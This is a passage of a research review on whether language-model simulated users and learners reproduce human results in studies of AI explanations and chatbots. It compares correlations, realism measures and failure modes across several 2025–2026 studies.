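The original materials for the loan study weren't available, so the models rated 200 new plans for 39 applicants in a German credit dataset. No people rated these plans, so the study can't show how closely the models' ratings match people's. The correlation, which ranged from 0.15 for o4-mini to 0.76 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, shows only that the models, like the people in the original study, tended to be less willing to carry out plans that required bigger changes.

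There is some evidence that the models' reasons resembled people's. Participants in the original study explained their ratings with comments such as "Because I think I can tackle it right now". Kenny and colleagues had another language model label the reasons in a sample of the simulated answers. Most of the 14 models were clearly more willing to carry out a plan when they described it as feasible, and less willing when they called the effort disproportionate. Other reasons that people gave were rare or showed no consistent pattern. The comparison is preliminary because it rests on only 13 quotations from participants.

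No model was best at everything. GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, at 0.88, ahead of the newer GPT-5.5 at 0.71. Claude 4.8 Opus ranked the conditions perfectly in the teaching and advice studies but scored −0.5 on improving a model. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest overall correlation, at 0.31, and its interval extended below zero. Many of the models' intervals overlap, so the results don't establish which model is the best simulator. Researchers would therefore do better to try several models from different developers.

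Improving a model was the hardest task to reproduce with confidence. Kenny and colleagues note that the differences between the human groups were small and that the dashboards overlapped, since one combined the other two. In a sample of 420 language-model responses, 21 per cent contradicted numbers or rules in the prompt. Progress was also hard to measure because each attempt was scored on 116 patients, and nearly half of the record-setting attempts in the sample beat the previous best by a single patient.

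If the order-preservation condition describes the results well, models should agree with people more often when the human difference is large. Kenny and colleagues checked this across 26 pairs of conditions from four of the studies and found a correlation of 0.54 between the size of the human difference and the share of models that put the pair in the same order as people did. It was rare for many models to get the order wrong when the human difference was large. The correlation is only a rough guide because the same condition appears in several pairs.

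### What the averages leave out

Kenny and colleagues take the correct rankings from the published human averages and treat them as fixed, but some of the differences behind them may not have been statistically significant. In the teaching study, for example, the three conditions were only about two percentage points apart. If Warren and colleagues repeated their study with new participants, the order might change, and a simulator that had matched the first result would then be wrong. The intervals in the table don't include this uncertainty.

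The simulated tasks also differed from the originals. The formula for blood alcohol is well known, so Kenny and colleagues replaced it in the teaching study with an invented rule about five unnamed variables, which stopped the models from answering from memory. As a result, people learned about a subject they had some experience of, while the models learned an abstract rule. Agreement between their results may show that counterfactual explanations are useful in many settings, without showing that the models learned from them as people did.

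The main averages leave out two sets of results. One comes from a second task in the advice study, in which people guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Kenny and colleagues reported it separately because the models did so well unaided that explanations could do little to improve their accuracy. The other is a second analysis of the loan study, which counted how many details a plan changed rather than how large the changes were. They give reasons for both omissions and report the omitted results, but the averages describe the tasks they considered suitable, and a researcher with a new task won't always know in advance whether it is suitable.

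The advice study also did not test over-reliance. It measured the share of correct answers, and a participant can reach the same share by following good advice or by ignoring bad advice. A simulator could therefore match the human ranking and still follow wrong advice much more or less often than people do. The condition without explanations also had no AI advice, so any improvement over it could come from the advice, the explanation or both.

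Simulated participants may also match human results because the model saw those results in training. When Kenny and colleagues asked GPT-4o to recall the ratings from the film study, its answers correlated only weakly with the published ratings (0.21). That makes simple memorisation less likely, at least for this study and this model. They note that a model's failure to recall a result on request doesn't prove that the result was absent from the training data or had no influence on the model's answers.

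### How many simulated participants are enough?

Kenny and colleagues estimated how many simulated answers a researcher needs by drawing smaller samples from their data and checking how often each sample put a pair of conditions in the same order as the full data. On average, samples of 100 did so 93.4 per cent of the time, and samples of 300 did so 96.7 per cent. They suggest 100 as a starting point, although some models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B, required many more.

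These percentages measure agreement with the model's own full ranking, not with the human ranking. A simulator that reliably puts the wrong explanation first would do very well on this test. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the simulated contrast, but that contrast still includes the error e_A − e_B from the equation above.

When Kenny and colleagues replaced a few words of the teaching prompts with synonyms, GPT-5 mini's most common answer stayed the same for 148 of 150 combinations of question and condition. This suggests that the model's answers depend little on the exact wording, but it doesn't show that they match people's answers.

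They advise including a condition with no explanation, sampling until the comparison of interest is clear, and using the results to decide which explanations are worth testing with people. They don't propose replacing the human test, and warn that doing so could favour explanations that work for models but not for the people affected by a decision.

### Predicting a model from its own explanations

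*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested simulatability directly, which the studies so far mostly did not, with people and language models doing much the same task. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and a language model's answer to it. They then predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without an explanation and later with the model's own account of the reasoning behind the answer they had seen.

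The 28 human participants, all students, made predictions about GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 per cent without explanations to 63.4 per cent with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Some participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a plausible detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new question.

The language models appeared to benefit far more than the human participants. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 31 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1 about 15. Hong and Roth call these models judges, although they took the participants' test and didn't rate the explanations. Taken at face value, the result would mean that the simulation correctly showed a benefit but made it at least seven times as large as the human one.

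However, the comparison isn't like for like. The language models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no. The language models were also given a larger set of questions, which included explanations from two models besides GPT-4.

The option to decline a question accounts for much of the gap. In one set of questions about GPT-4, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 35.8 per cent without explanations to 65.9 per cent with them. The share of questions it attempted rose from 44 to 77 per cent. Its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 80.8 to 85.4 per cent, so the explanations mainly led it to answer more questions. A researcher comparing simulated and human gains has to give both groups the same choices.

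Hong and Roth also compared the models' individual predictions with people's. A language model gave the same answer as the human participant 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them. Random guessing would have matched people 50 per cent of the time. The simulation therefore reproduced the finding that explanations help, but it poorly predicted which questions people would get right.

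The human gain was also only two points. If a simulator's errors with and without explanations differed by more than that in the wrong direction, the explanations would appear to do harm. The human study had only 28 participants, so the gain might not appear again in a second study.

### How well do people agree with each other?

We should not expect a simulator to match individual people better than they match one another. *HF4Rec* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares these two kinds of agreement for explanations of product and business recommendations, such as a sentence about why someone might like a skin cream. Ten students and a language model rated how informative and how persuasive the same explanations were, on a scale from 1 to 3. The language model served as a judge model, so the study is evidence about ratings, not about what anyone learned.

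Tang and colleagues calculated rank correlations between pairs of students, and between the students and the model. For informativeness, the average was 0.44 between students and 0.37 between students and the model. For persuasiveness, the averages were 0.40 between students and 0.45 between students and the model. In six of the 12 comparisons that make up these averages, the correlation between the students and the model was higher than the correlation between students.

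Tang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can stand in for human raters. It does show that a correlation of 0.4 with an individual isn't necessarily a failure, because people differ that much among themselves. But matching that figure is a weak test, because random variation in each student's ratings lowers the correlation between any two students. A model with steadier ratings can reach the same figure while missing part of what the students have in common. Studies of explanations usually need the average opinion of many people, so a better test would compare the model with the group's average, and each student with the average of the others.

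Tang and colleagues tested three explainers, each in an original version and two improved versions. For all three, the students' average ratings put the versions in the same order as the model's. As in the drink-driving study, the model reproduced the comparison between conditions better than the individual ratings.

The sample was small, with 30 recommendations from each of two datasets. Tang and colleagues had also trained the improved versions to produce explanations that a language model would score highly for informativeness and persuasiveness. A language model was therefore likely to rate those versions higher whether or not people preferred them, and this kind of error favours one explainer over another. The students did prefer them, but no one could have known that from the model's ratings alone.

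## Do simulated and real users agree when the explanation is a conversation?

Simulated and real users agree only partly, and the evidence comes from conversations that don't explain an AI model. In maths tutoring, tests with simulated users ranked chatbots in roughly the same order as tests with people did. In customer service, a chatbot succeeded more often with most of the simulated users than with real ones. No published study appears to have tested the same conversational explainer of an AI model with both simulated and real users.

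### How one message changes the explanation

When the explanation is fixed, a simulator's mistakes affect only its own answers, but in a conversation they also affect what the explainer says next. Suppose the woman who was refused a loan types "would closing the card help?" A simulated applicant with the same profile might write a longer message that mentions the card, the late payments and the plan to reapply, then asks what to change first. The real applicant gets a reply about one card, while the simulated one gets a list of changes, including some the real applicant might never have asked about. Their second questions will probably differ even more, because they are reacting to different replies. If the simulated applicant then does better on the test, the researcher can't easily tell whether it made better use of its explanation or received a better one.

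*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often simulated and human answers differ in a single turn. Annotators read a description of what a user wanted and an unfinished dialogue, then gave the user's next answer by selecting or ranking options. They agreed with each other 72.2 per cent of the time on 272 test cases, while DeepSeek R1, playing the user, agreed with them 67.7 per cent of the time. The model's figure is probably too high, because the researchers scored it against the answers on which the annotators had agreed. Messages in an ordinary conversation also leave far more room for disagreement than a set of options does.

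If a simulator matched a person's choice 67.7 per cent of the time at every turn, regardless of earlier turns, it would make the same five choices in a row only 14 per cent of the time. Two people who agreed 72.2 per cent of the time would do so 20 per cent of the time. Researchers therefore can't expect a simulated conversation to reproduce a particular human one. They only need the simulated and human averages over many conversations to be similar, or at least the simulator's errors to be about the same size with each explainer.

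### The closest study had no simulated explainees

SimXAI (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a new conversational layer for systems such as TalkToModel. It replaces the parts of TalkToModel that interpret questions and word the replies with a single language model, which reads the conversation, selects which of a set of functions to run, and puts the result into words. The classifier and the explanation methods stay the same, so any difference in the results should come from the conversation.

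The first of SimXAI's two evaluations used prepared questions and dialogues. SimXAI chose the right function for 86 per cent of single questions, 88 per cent of questions in short dialogues, and 92.5 and 96 per cent of questions in two sets of longer dialogues. More than 91 per cent of its replies were faithful to what the function had returned. GPT-5.1 wrote the longer dialogues, including the user's lines, and five members of the research group gave them an average of 3.75 out of 5 for realism. GPT-5.1 wasn't a simulated explainee, because it wrote those lines in advance and never responded to SimXAI's replies.

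In the second evaluation, thirty people without specialist knowledge used both versions in random order and answered questions about a diabetes model, such as what it would predict for a patient whose glucose was higher.

| | TalkToModel | With SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, leaving out questions marked "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct, counting those questions as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
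| Turns per session | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Participants who preferred it | 16.7% | 80.0% |

Both evaluations favour SimXAI, but we can't say the first predicted the second, because Nguyen and colleagues give no automatic score for TalkToModel to compare with SimXAI's. SimXAI could have scored just as well on the prepared dialogues even if people had found it no more useful than TalkToModel. The human study measured whether people could get answers from the system while using it, not whether they could predict the diabetes model's behaviour afterwards.

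The 59 per cent figure suggests that accuracy depends on who takes part, since Slack and colleagues' machine-learning professionals correctly answered every question they completed with TalkToModel. The questions were different, but the gap is large enough that results from a simulator built to resemble one of these groups might be of little use in predicting how the other would perform.

Simulated explainees might well have underestimated SimXAI's advantage. In one example, a user asked what would happen if a patient's glucose was 50, and then "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel left the glucose at 50 and changed the patient's body mass index to 105. A simulated user that spelled out "glucose" in every question would never have run into this problem. Simulated users like this would make TalkToModel look better without doing much for SimXAI, which would shrink the measured difference between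 the two systems. Checking this would take fairly little work, since Nguyen and colleagues have released their code and already have the human results.

### Tutoring and document writing

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct comparison in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations between people and nine language models, 450 on maths tutoring and 459 on writing a document. The 107 participants chose their own maths problem or writing topic, talked to the assistant for more than 20 minutes on average, and rated the interaction from 1 to 10. The tutored participants also submitted a final answer.

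Dou and colleagues then had GPT-4o take the user's place. The plain version received the task and some background, and reasoned about the conversation before writing each message. Other versions also received a profile covering one or more of what the person knew or wanted, how they wrote, and how they interacted (for example, how often they asked for clarification). After each simulated conversation, a judge model rated the assistant from 1 to 10, so the study tested the simulator and the judge together. When the judge rated the real conversations instead, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 in tutoring and 0.89 in writing, so some of the disagreement would remain even with a perfect simulator.

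They measured realism by giving GPT-4o a real and a simulated conversation and asking which one involved the real user. If the two were indistinguishable, GPT-4o would be right 50 per cent of the time. It also rated the similarity of the messages on a five-point scale.

In tutoring, people wrote 15.5 words per message and the plain simulator wrote 89.5. Giving the simulator a profile of the person's interaction style reduced this to 23.5 and raised its rank correlation with human ratings from 0.61 to 0.77. But the simulator with the profile did slightly worse than the plain one on the first realism measure, at 14.5 points from 50 per cent compared with 12.8. The version that was hardest to tell from a person (5.1 points away) had a correlation of only 0.63, which suggests that a simulator can sound more like a person without being much better at ranking tutors.

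More detailed profiles didn't always help. When Dou and colleagues added the person's knowledge and writing style to the interaction profile, the correlation fell from 0.77 to 0.65. A profile of knowledge alone reached 0.70, which is a little surprising because we might expect a learner's knowledge to matter most in tutoring.

The final answers are closer to the outcomes that matter for explanations. Dou and colleagues checked whether simulated users got the same problems right as the real users did, and scored the match with an F1 measure averaged over right and wrong answers. A simulator that guessed at random, but with the right proportion of correct answers, would score about 0.50. The interaction profile scored 0.67, compared with 0.61 for the plain version and 0.65 for an even simpler one that skipped the reasoning step, so the profile was barely better than the simplest prompt. Solving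 a problem with a tutor's help also doesn't show that the user learned from it, and nobody took a second test alone.

Writing tasks are less like explanation, because the user supplies much of the information and the assistant produces the document. On these tasks, giving the simulator a full profile raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70. A plain simulator that was told only how long its messages should be reached 0.71, so a single line about length might provide much of the gain from a long profile.

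GPT-4o extracted each profile from the same human conversation that the simulated one would replace, an advantage that a new study wouldn't have. The profile could include how confident or frustrated the person had seemed, and a poor tutor may have caused that frustration. The profile may therefore have given the simulator some information about the assistant's quality, which would raise the correlation. Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants, including newer models such as GPT-5, but had no human ratings of the newer ones to check the ranking against.

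Simulated users cost far less per conversation than people. A tutoring conversation cost nine cents with the interaction profile and $5.33 with a person, while a writing conversation cost ten cents with the full profile and $6.50 with a person. Even the most expensive simulator cost less than 3 per cent as much as people. But finding a good simulator was expensive. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting the human conversations and about $50,000 running language models across all their experiments, so the low price per conversation saves money mainly when other researchers can reuse the result.

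### What a correlation of 0.7 allows

The correlations of 0.77 and 0.70 depend on how Dou and colleagues grouped the conversations. They split the conversations of each of the nine assistants into three groups, by maths problem difficulty or document type, and compared the average ratings of the 27 groups. They also reported correlations for single conversations and for the assistants as a whole.

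| | Tutoring, plain | Tutoring, interaction profile | Writing, plain | Writing, full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversations | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Nine assistants | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to someone choosing between explainers. It is easier to interpret as the number of pairs of assistants that simulated and real users rank in the same order. This number can be calculated from Kendall's τ, another rank correlation that Dou and colleagues report. Nine assistants form 36 pairs, and random guessing would match people's order on about 18. In tutoring, the plain simulator agreed with people on 34 pairs and the profiled one on 31. In writing, the plain simulator agreed on 21 and the profiled one on 23, which is not much better than chance.

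So the profile made no clear difference to the ranking of tutors, which was already good without it. With only nine assistants, a difference of three pairs may be chance. The result in writing was poor because people gave seven of the nine assistants similar average ratings, between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, so their order could easily change in a repeat of the study. The other two, both from Microsoft's small Phi-3 family, scored 7.45 and 5.92, and the simulation detected differences of that size. The Pearson correlation, which accounts for how far apart the scores are, was 0.93 on the same nine averages.

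This fits the order-preservation condition from the tests with fixed explanations. A simulator with a correlation of around 0.7 can reasonably be used to drop an assistant that does much worse than the rest, but it isn't reliable enough to choose between two good ones. Its ratings also can't be used to estimate how highly people would rate either one, because adding two points to every simulated rating would leave the correlation unchanged.

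It is also weak evidence about individuals. A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation between single conversations unexplained, although one person's result doesn't reliably predict another's either. In 34 cases, two participants worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant, and in about a third of those pairs only one participant got the right answer.

### When the user leaves things out

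A good explanation depends on the question, and people often ask poor ones. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, measured how much this can change a comparison between two models. People answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning after talking to either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate when the models answered alone, but the gap was nine points when people used them, or five if the person had first tried the question unaided.

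Real users narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and Llama in two ways. They left out parts of the question or made it ambiguous, which reduced GPT-4o's advantage, and they sometimes noticed mistakes in the reasoning, which helped Llama more because it made more of them. A simulated user that pasted in the whole question and accepted the reply would miss both effects and would probably exaggerate the difference between the two models.

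Chang and colleagues also built a user simulator for this task. Fine-tuning it on some of the real conversations raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy on new questions by 0.22 to 0.26. The fine-tuning required thousands of human conversations about the same kind of question, and nobody has yet collected a comparable set for explanations of AI models.

A medical trial shows how poorly people can do with a model's help when the missing information matters. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. Three language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than a control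 group who used whatever source they liked. Bean and colleagues report that tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that in 30 of the conversations, which the researchers read, participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. Someone asking about a refused loan could likewise forget to mention a second card.

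### Customer service with 451 people

The least favourable result comes from a task further from explanation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a test in which a chatbot handles requests from customers of an airline or an online shop and must follow company policy and make the right changes to a database. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer instead, in three groups that each covered the same 165 tasks, and compared these people with 31 simulators. The chatbot was GPT-5.2 throughout.

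They combined the results into a User-Sim Index, which is the plain average of six scores out of 100. The first four compare how people and simulators behaved: their style of communication, how much information they gave, how they sought clarification, and how they reacted when things went wrong. Each is an average over several features, such as the percentage of polite messages. For a feature with the value M in the simulator and H in people, the score is:

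100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3 per cent of people's. The formula gives 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Equal percentages would have given 100.

The fifth score measures how closely the chatbot's success with the simulator matches its success with people. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, measured the gap in success rate at each level, and subtracted the average gap, in percentage points, from 100. The sixth score is 100 minus the average difference between a model's answers to a feedback survey and people's answers, as a percentage of the scale.

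The table shows scores for the best simulator (DeepSeek V3.1), GPT-4o, and UserLM-8B, which Naous and colleagues trained on real chatbot users' messages. The first column compares the groups of people with one another, which gives a realistic ceiling for the simulators' scores.

| | People | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
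| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reaction to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Task outcomes | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

The index obscures differences between style and task outcomes. GPT-4o was very unlike people in style, yet its average gap in task outcomes was 9.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. The ranking also depends on the choice to weight the index's components equally. GPT-4o would rank above DeepSeek on outcomes alone and below it on style alone.

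Overall success rates with most of the general-purpose simulators were still too high. The chatbot completed 63.6 per cent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 per cent with these simulators. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators revealing everything at once and cooperating when the chatbot makes mistakes. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier gave a name and postcode when asked, and later wasn't sure which order it was in. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, volunteered that it couldn't remember the order number and finished in three turns.

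All four simulators specially trained to act like users or people, including UserLM-8B, produced lower success rates than humans did. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because these smaller models were bad at following the instructions for the role, not because they were more realistic. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

The feedback was also too positive. Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1 most closely, using it here as a judge model to rate the same conversations that people had rated. It rated the chatbot 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale for seeming human, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use it again. It rated task success slightly lower than people did.

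The human data has weaknesses too. The participants were playing customers and had nothing of their own at stake. GPT-5 also screened the human conversations for quality. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had judged acceptable. If the screening removed people who behaved oddly but in good faith, the real gap may be larger than the index indicates.

### Why the two verdicts differ

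Dou and colleagues call their simulators a practical alternative to human evaluation, while Zhou and colleagues warn that claims about real users need separate checks with people. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do, because the two groups measured different kinds of agreement. Dou and colleagues compared nine assistants and checked whether the simulators' ratings put them in the right order. Zhou and colleagues collected human data on only one chatbot, so they could measure how high scores were and how users behaved, but not how chatbots ranked. A simulator that overstated every chatbot's success rate by 14 points would do badly on their measures but would still rank the chatbots correctly.

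The difference between the tasks probably matters too. Much of the difficulty in customer service is getting the necessary details from the customer, so a simulator that volunteers them does part of the chatbot's job. In maths tutoring, the assistant supplies most of the knowledge, so a forthcoming student makes less difference. Explaining a credit model resembles both tasks. The explainer supplies the knowledge of how the model behaves, but it also has to find out what the applicant has misunderstood, and a simulated applicant that states its misconception in the first message would make this too easy.

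The two groups also gave their simulators different information. Dou and colleagues described how a particular person had behaved in the conversation to be simulated. Zhou and colleagues mostly used τ-bench's standard instructions, but they also tested a more elaborate prompt on 50 tasks. It told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration, based on what they had learned about people. The share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the human 11 per cent. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7 to 13 per cent, further from the human 6 per cent, and the model's User-Sim Index worsened from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a small test of one prompt on one model, so it doesn't rule out a better prompt.

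Finally, the index penalises differences in style that may have little effect on a comparison. In Dou and colleagues' tutoring data, a profile of the person's writing style alone raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.62.

Neither study reports how much the inflation of success rates differs between explainers, which is the most important number for a researcher comparing two of them. The difference could be large if one explainer is good at drawing out a hesitant user and the other relies on being told everything. Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with a second chatbot, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and five of the simulators ranked in largely the same order of realism. But no people talked to the second chatbot, so the repeat can't show whether the inflation was the same for both.

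## Can a model that already knows the answer play someone who does not?

Language models can sound like novices, but they often show knowledge a novice wouldn't have, and so far they have reproduced novices' mistakes poorly. A simulated user may therefore pass the final test using what it knew before the conversation. Its score is weak evidence about the explainer unless the researcher also knows how the same simulator would have scored without an explanation.

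How serious this problem is depends on what is being explained. Fichtel and colleagues' participants learned about a board game, black holes and sleep. Language models have trained on plenty of text about all three, so a simulated participant could probably answer many of the test questions before the chat began. But their training data presumably doesn't show how a particular bank's credit model treats an applicant who closes her oldest card, so the simulator has to learn this from the explainer or guess. It can still guess well, because most credit models penalise late payments and high balances. Only cases where the bank's model does something unexpected show clearly whether the simulator learned anything about it.

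A model trained to be good at almost everything has to act like someone who knows only part of a subject. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*. They argue that a model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its mistakes may look like slips added to an expert's answer and lack the consistent misunderstanding behind a real learner's errors. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, but others have since measured parts of the problem.

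### Good scores without an explanation

The clearest measurements come from tests of simulatability. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the human participants in these tests with language models. The language model reads a description of a classification task, such as identifying a person's profession from a short biography, and studies example texts with the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers to new texts. Some prompts also explain the classifier, but none explain its answers to the test texts. Running 24,560 settings with GPT-4o mini cost about $7.

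*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), by some of the same researchers, repeated and extended this work on six datasets with four fairly small simulators: Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. The simplest prompt contained only the task and the class names. A fuller one added 20 examples with the classifier's answers. The remaining prompts added one of three kinds of explanation: concepts (lists of words that describe patterns inside the classifier, marked as counting for or against a class), importance scores for each word in the examples, or short written reasons. The researchers compared each of these with the matching prompt without an explanation.

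The explanations made little difference. With Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, average scores were around 0.64 to 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match, and concepts generally added only 0.01 to 0.03. Word scores produced a significant gain only with Qwen, and written reasons produced no significant gain. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation than with none.

On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with the barest prompt, which contained no information about the classifier's behaviour. This is more surprising than it sounds, because the researchers had chosen the texts so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the other half. The score is therefore the average of two agreement rates:

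score = ½ × (agreement where the classifier is right) + ½ × (agreement where it is wrong)

A simulator that always gave the correct class would agree with the classifier on every text the classifier got right and on none it got wrong, so it would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it would also have to match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, since ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. If it agreed on only 90 per cent of the texts the classifier got right, it would have to match half of the errors.

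A simulator can match a classifier's errors without any information about them if the same texts mislead both models. The researchers deliberately chose professions that the classifier tended to confuse, such as physician and surgeon, and a biography that misleads one model may well mislead another. A score of 0.7 could therefore look like evidence that a simulator had learned how the classifier works when it had only made some of the same mistakes on the same texts.

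The simulators also relied on prior knowledge when given film reviews, but scored lower. With the barest prompt, all four correctly identified whether a review was positive or negative more than 90 per cent of the time. But whichever prompt they received, they matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 per cent of reviews, because they were judging the reviews themselves instead of predicting the classifier's answers. Explicitly telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even where the simulator disagreed, generally lowered scores.

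The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the "dentist" class with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Qwen's average score on these biographies was 0.712 with both methods.

These results could mean that the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators ignored useful information because classifying the text themselves was easier. The researchers favour the second possibility, which they call the shortcut hypothesis, but say their evidence doesn't establish that the explanations went unused. The hypothesis is more plausible because explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators did worse unaided.

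All of these explanations were fixed, so the simulators couldn't ask about a case that was unclear. The study also used only models with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might use an explanation better, but they would probably also be better at the task itself.

### Why hiding the class names isn't enough

Poché and colleagues had already tried to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". Recognising a surgeon's biography is then not enough to choose the right label. The simulator has to infer what the labels mean from the examples and explanations, and with neither it should do no better than chance.

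But hiding the class names rewards any explanation that reveals what the labels mean. The 2026 study showed this with a deliberately useless explanation that gave only the name of each class as its concept. With the names visible, its average score was within 0.002 of the score with no explanation. With the names hidden, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method. The explanation contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it revealed that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", so the simulator could classify the biographies itself.

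The best real method scored about 0.116 higher than no explanation, and all of that gain could have come from revealing the labels. Removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fully prevent this, because synonyms and descriptions can also reveal the class. For example, "D.D.S." and "teeth" identify the dentist class almost as well as "dentist" does. The same would happen with a credit model whose decisions were labelled 0 and 1. An explanation that late payments count towards 1 would show that 1 means refusal, and the simulator could then predict many of the other decisions from general knowledge.

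The researchers recommend including such a label-revealing explanation as a control whenever the class names are hidden. They also advise choosing more test cases that the classifier gets wrong, and using new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve unaided. They recommend testing several simulators, preferably capable ones, and running enough repetitions for stable estimates. Reports should include the results for each simulator, and the size of any gain as well as its statistical significance. Most of this advice would apply equally to conversations.

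### Simulated pupils rarely make the right mistakes

Tutoring tests more directly whether a simulator can play someone who doesn't know the answer, because researchers can compare its messages with what real pupils wrote. Scarlatos and colleagues evaluated their simulated maths pupils on linguistic, behavioural and cognitive measures. The linguistic measures compare meaning and wording, and the behavioural ones check whether the message makes the same kind of move. The cognitive measures check whether the simulator is right when the pupil was right, whether it makes the same error, and whether its message implies a similar change in knowledge. To measure that change, another model estimates from the dialogue which skills the pupil has mastered.

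The table compares two prompted models with a fine-tuned model before and after preference optimisation. For preference optimisation, the researchers scored several candidate replies on their measures and trained the model to favour the better reply in each pair.

| | Role instruction (GPT-4.1) | Reasoning model (GPT-5 mini) | Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model | The same model after preference optimisation |
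|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong when the pupil was | 59% | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| Same error, where the pupil made one | 2.2% | 0.9% | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| Similar change in knowledge (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Similar meaning (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The prompted models look slightly better in the first row only because they, like the pupils, gave mostly correct answers. A simulator that is almost never wrong can still do fairly well on that measure, but it is unsuitable for testing a tutor. GPT-5 mini matched pupils' moves and wording better than GPT-4.1 with the role instruction did, but matched less than half as many of their errors.

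Preference optimisation slightly improved most measures but made the model's errors match the pupil's less well. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest this happened because the fine-tuned model produced the pupil's error so rarely that the training had few good examples to reward. Three evaluators with experience of maths teaching or tutoring checked some of the messages and found a similar pattern. The optimised model made the pupil's error in 6 per cent of cases, and GPT-4.1 with the role instruction did so in 4 per cent.

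These percentages are hard to judge without knowing how predictable the errors were. Even a teacher who knew the pupil well might often fail to guess the exact mistake, and Scarlatos and colleagues say the best achievable score is unknown. To test an explainer, it would be enough for simulated learners as a group to make similar errors about as often as real ones, without predicting each individual's errors. The prompted models didn't meet this standard either, because they were right too often.

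### Knowledge that slips out in conversation

A detailed description of what the learner knows doesn't reliably prevent this. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils with such written profiles. The researchers selected conversations with at least one departure from the profile, so the study doesn't measure how common departures are. In the three lessons, 37, 67 and 55 per cent of the departures involved knowledge or methods that the pupil shouldn't have had.

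The researchers then retested cases of excess knowledge from two of the lessons. GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played these pupils, broke the profile again in 61.7 per cent of the subtraction cases when it received only the teacher's question, and in 70.0 to 90.0 per cent when it also received the earlier conversation in one of three forms. In the science lesson, it did so in 21.6 per cent of cases with the question alone and 33.3 to 47.1 per cent with the conversation. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because replaying the conversation recreates the conditions in which the model had already failed.

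This could distort the measured learning gain. If a simulated applicant takes its first test in a separate session, it may play the novice convincingly and get many questions wrong. If the conversation then makes it play the novice less convincingly, it will do better on the second test even if the explainer taught it nothing, and the researcher will count the difference as learning.

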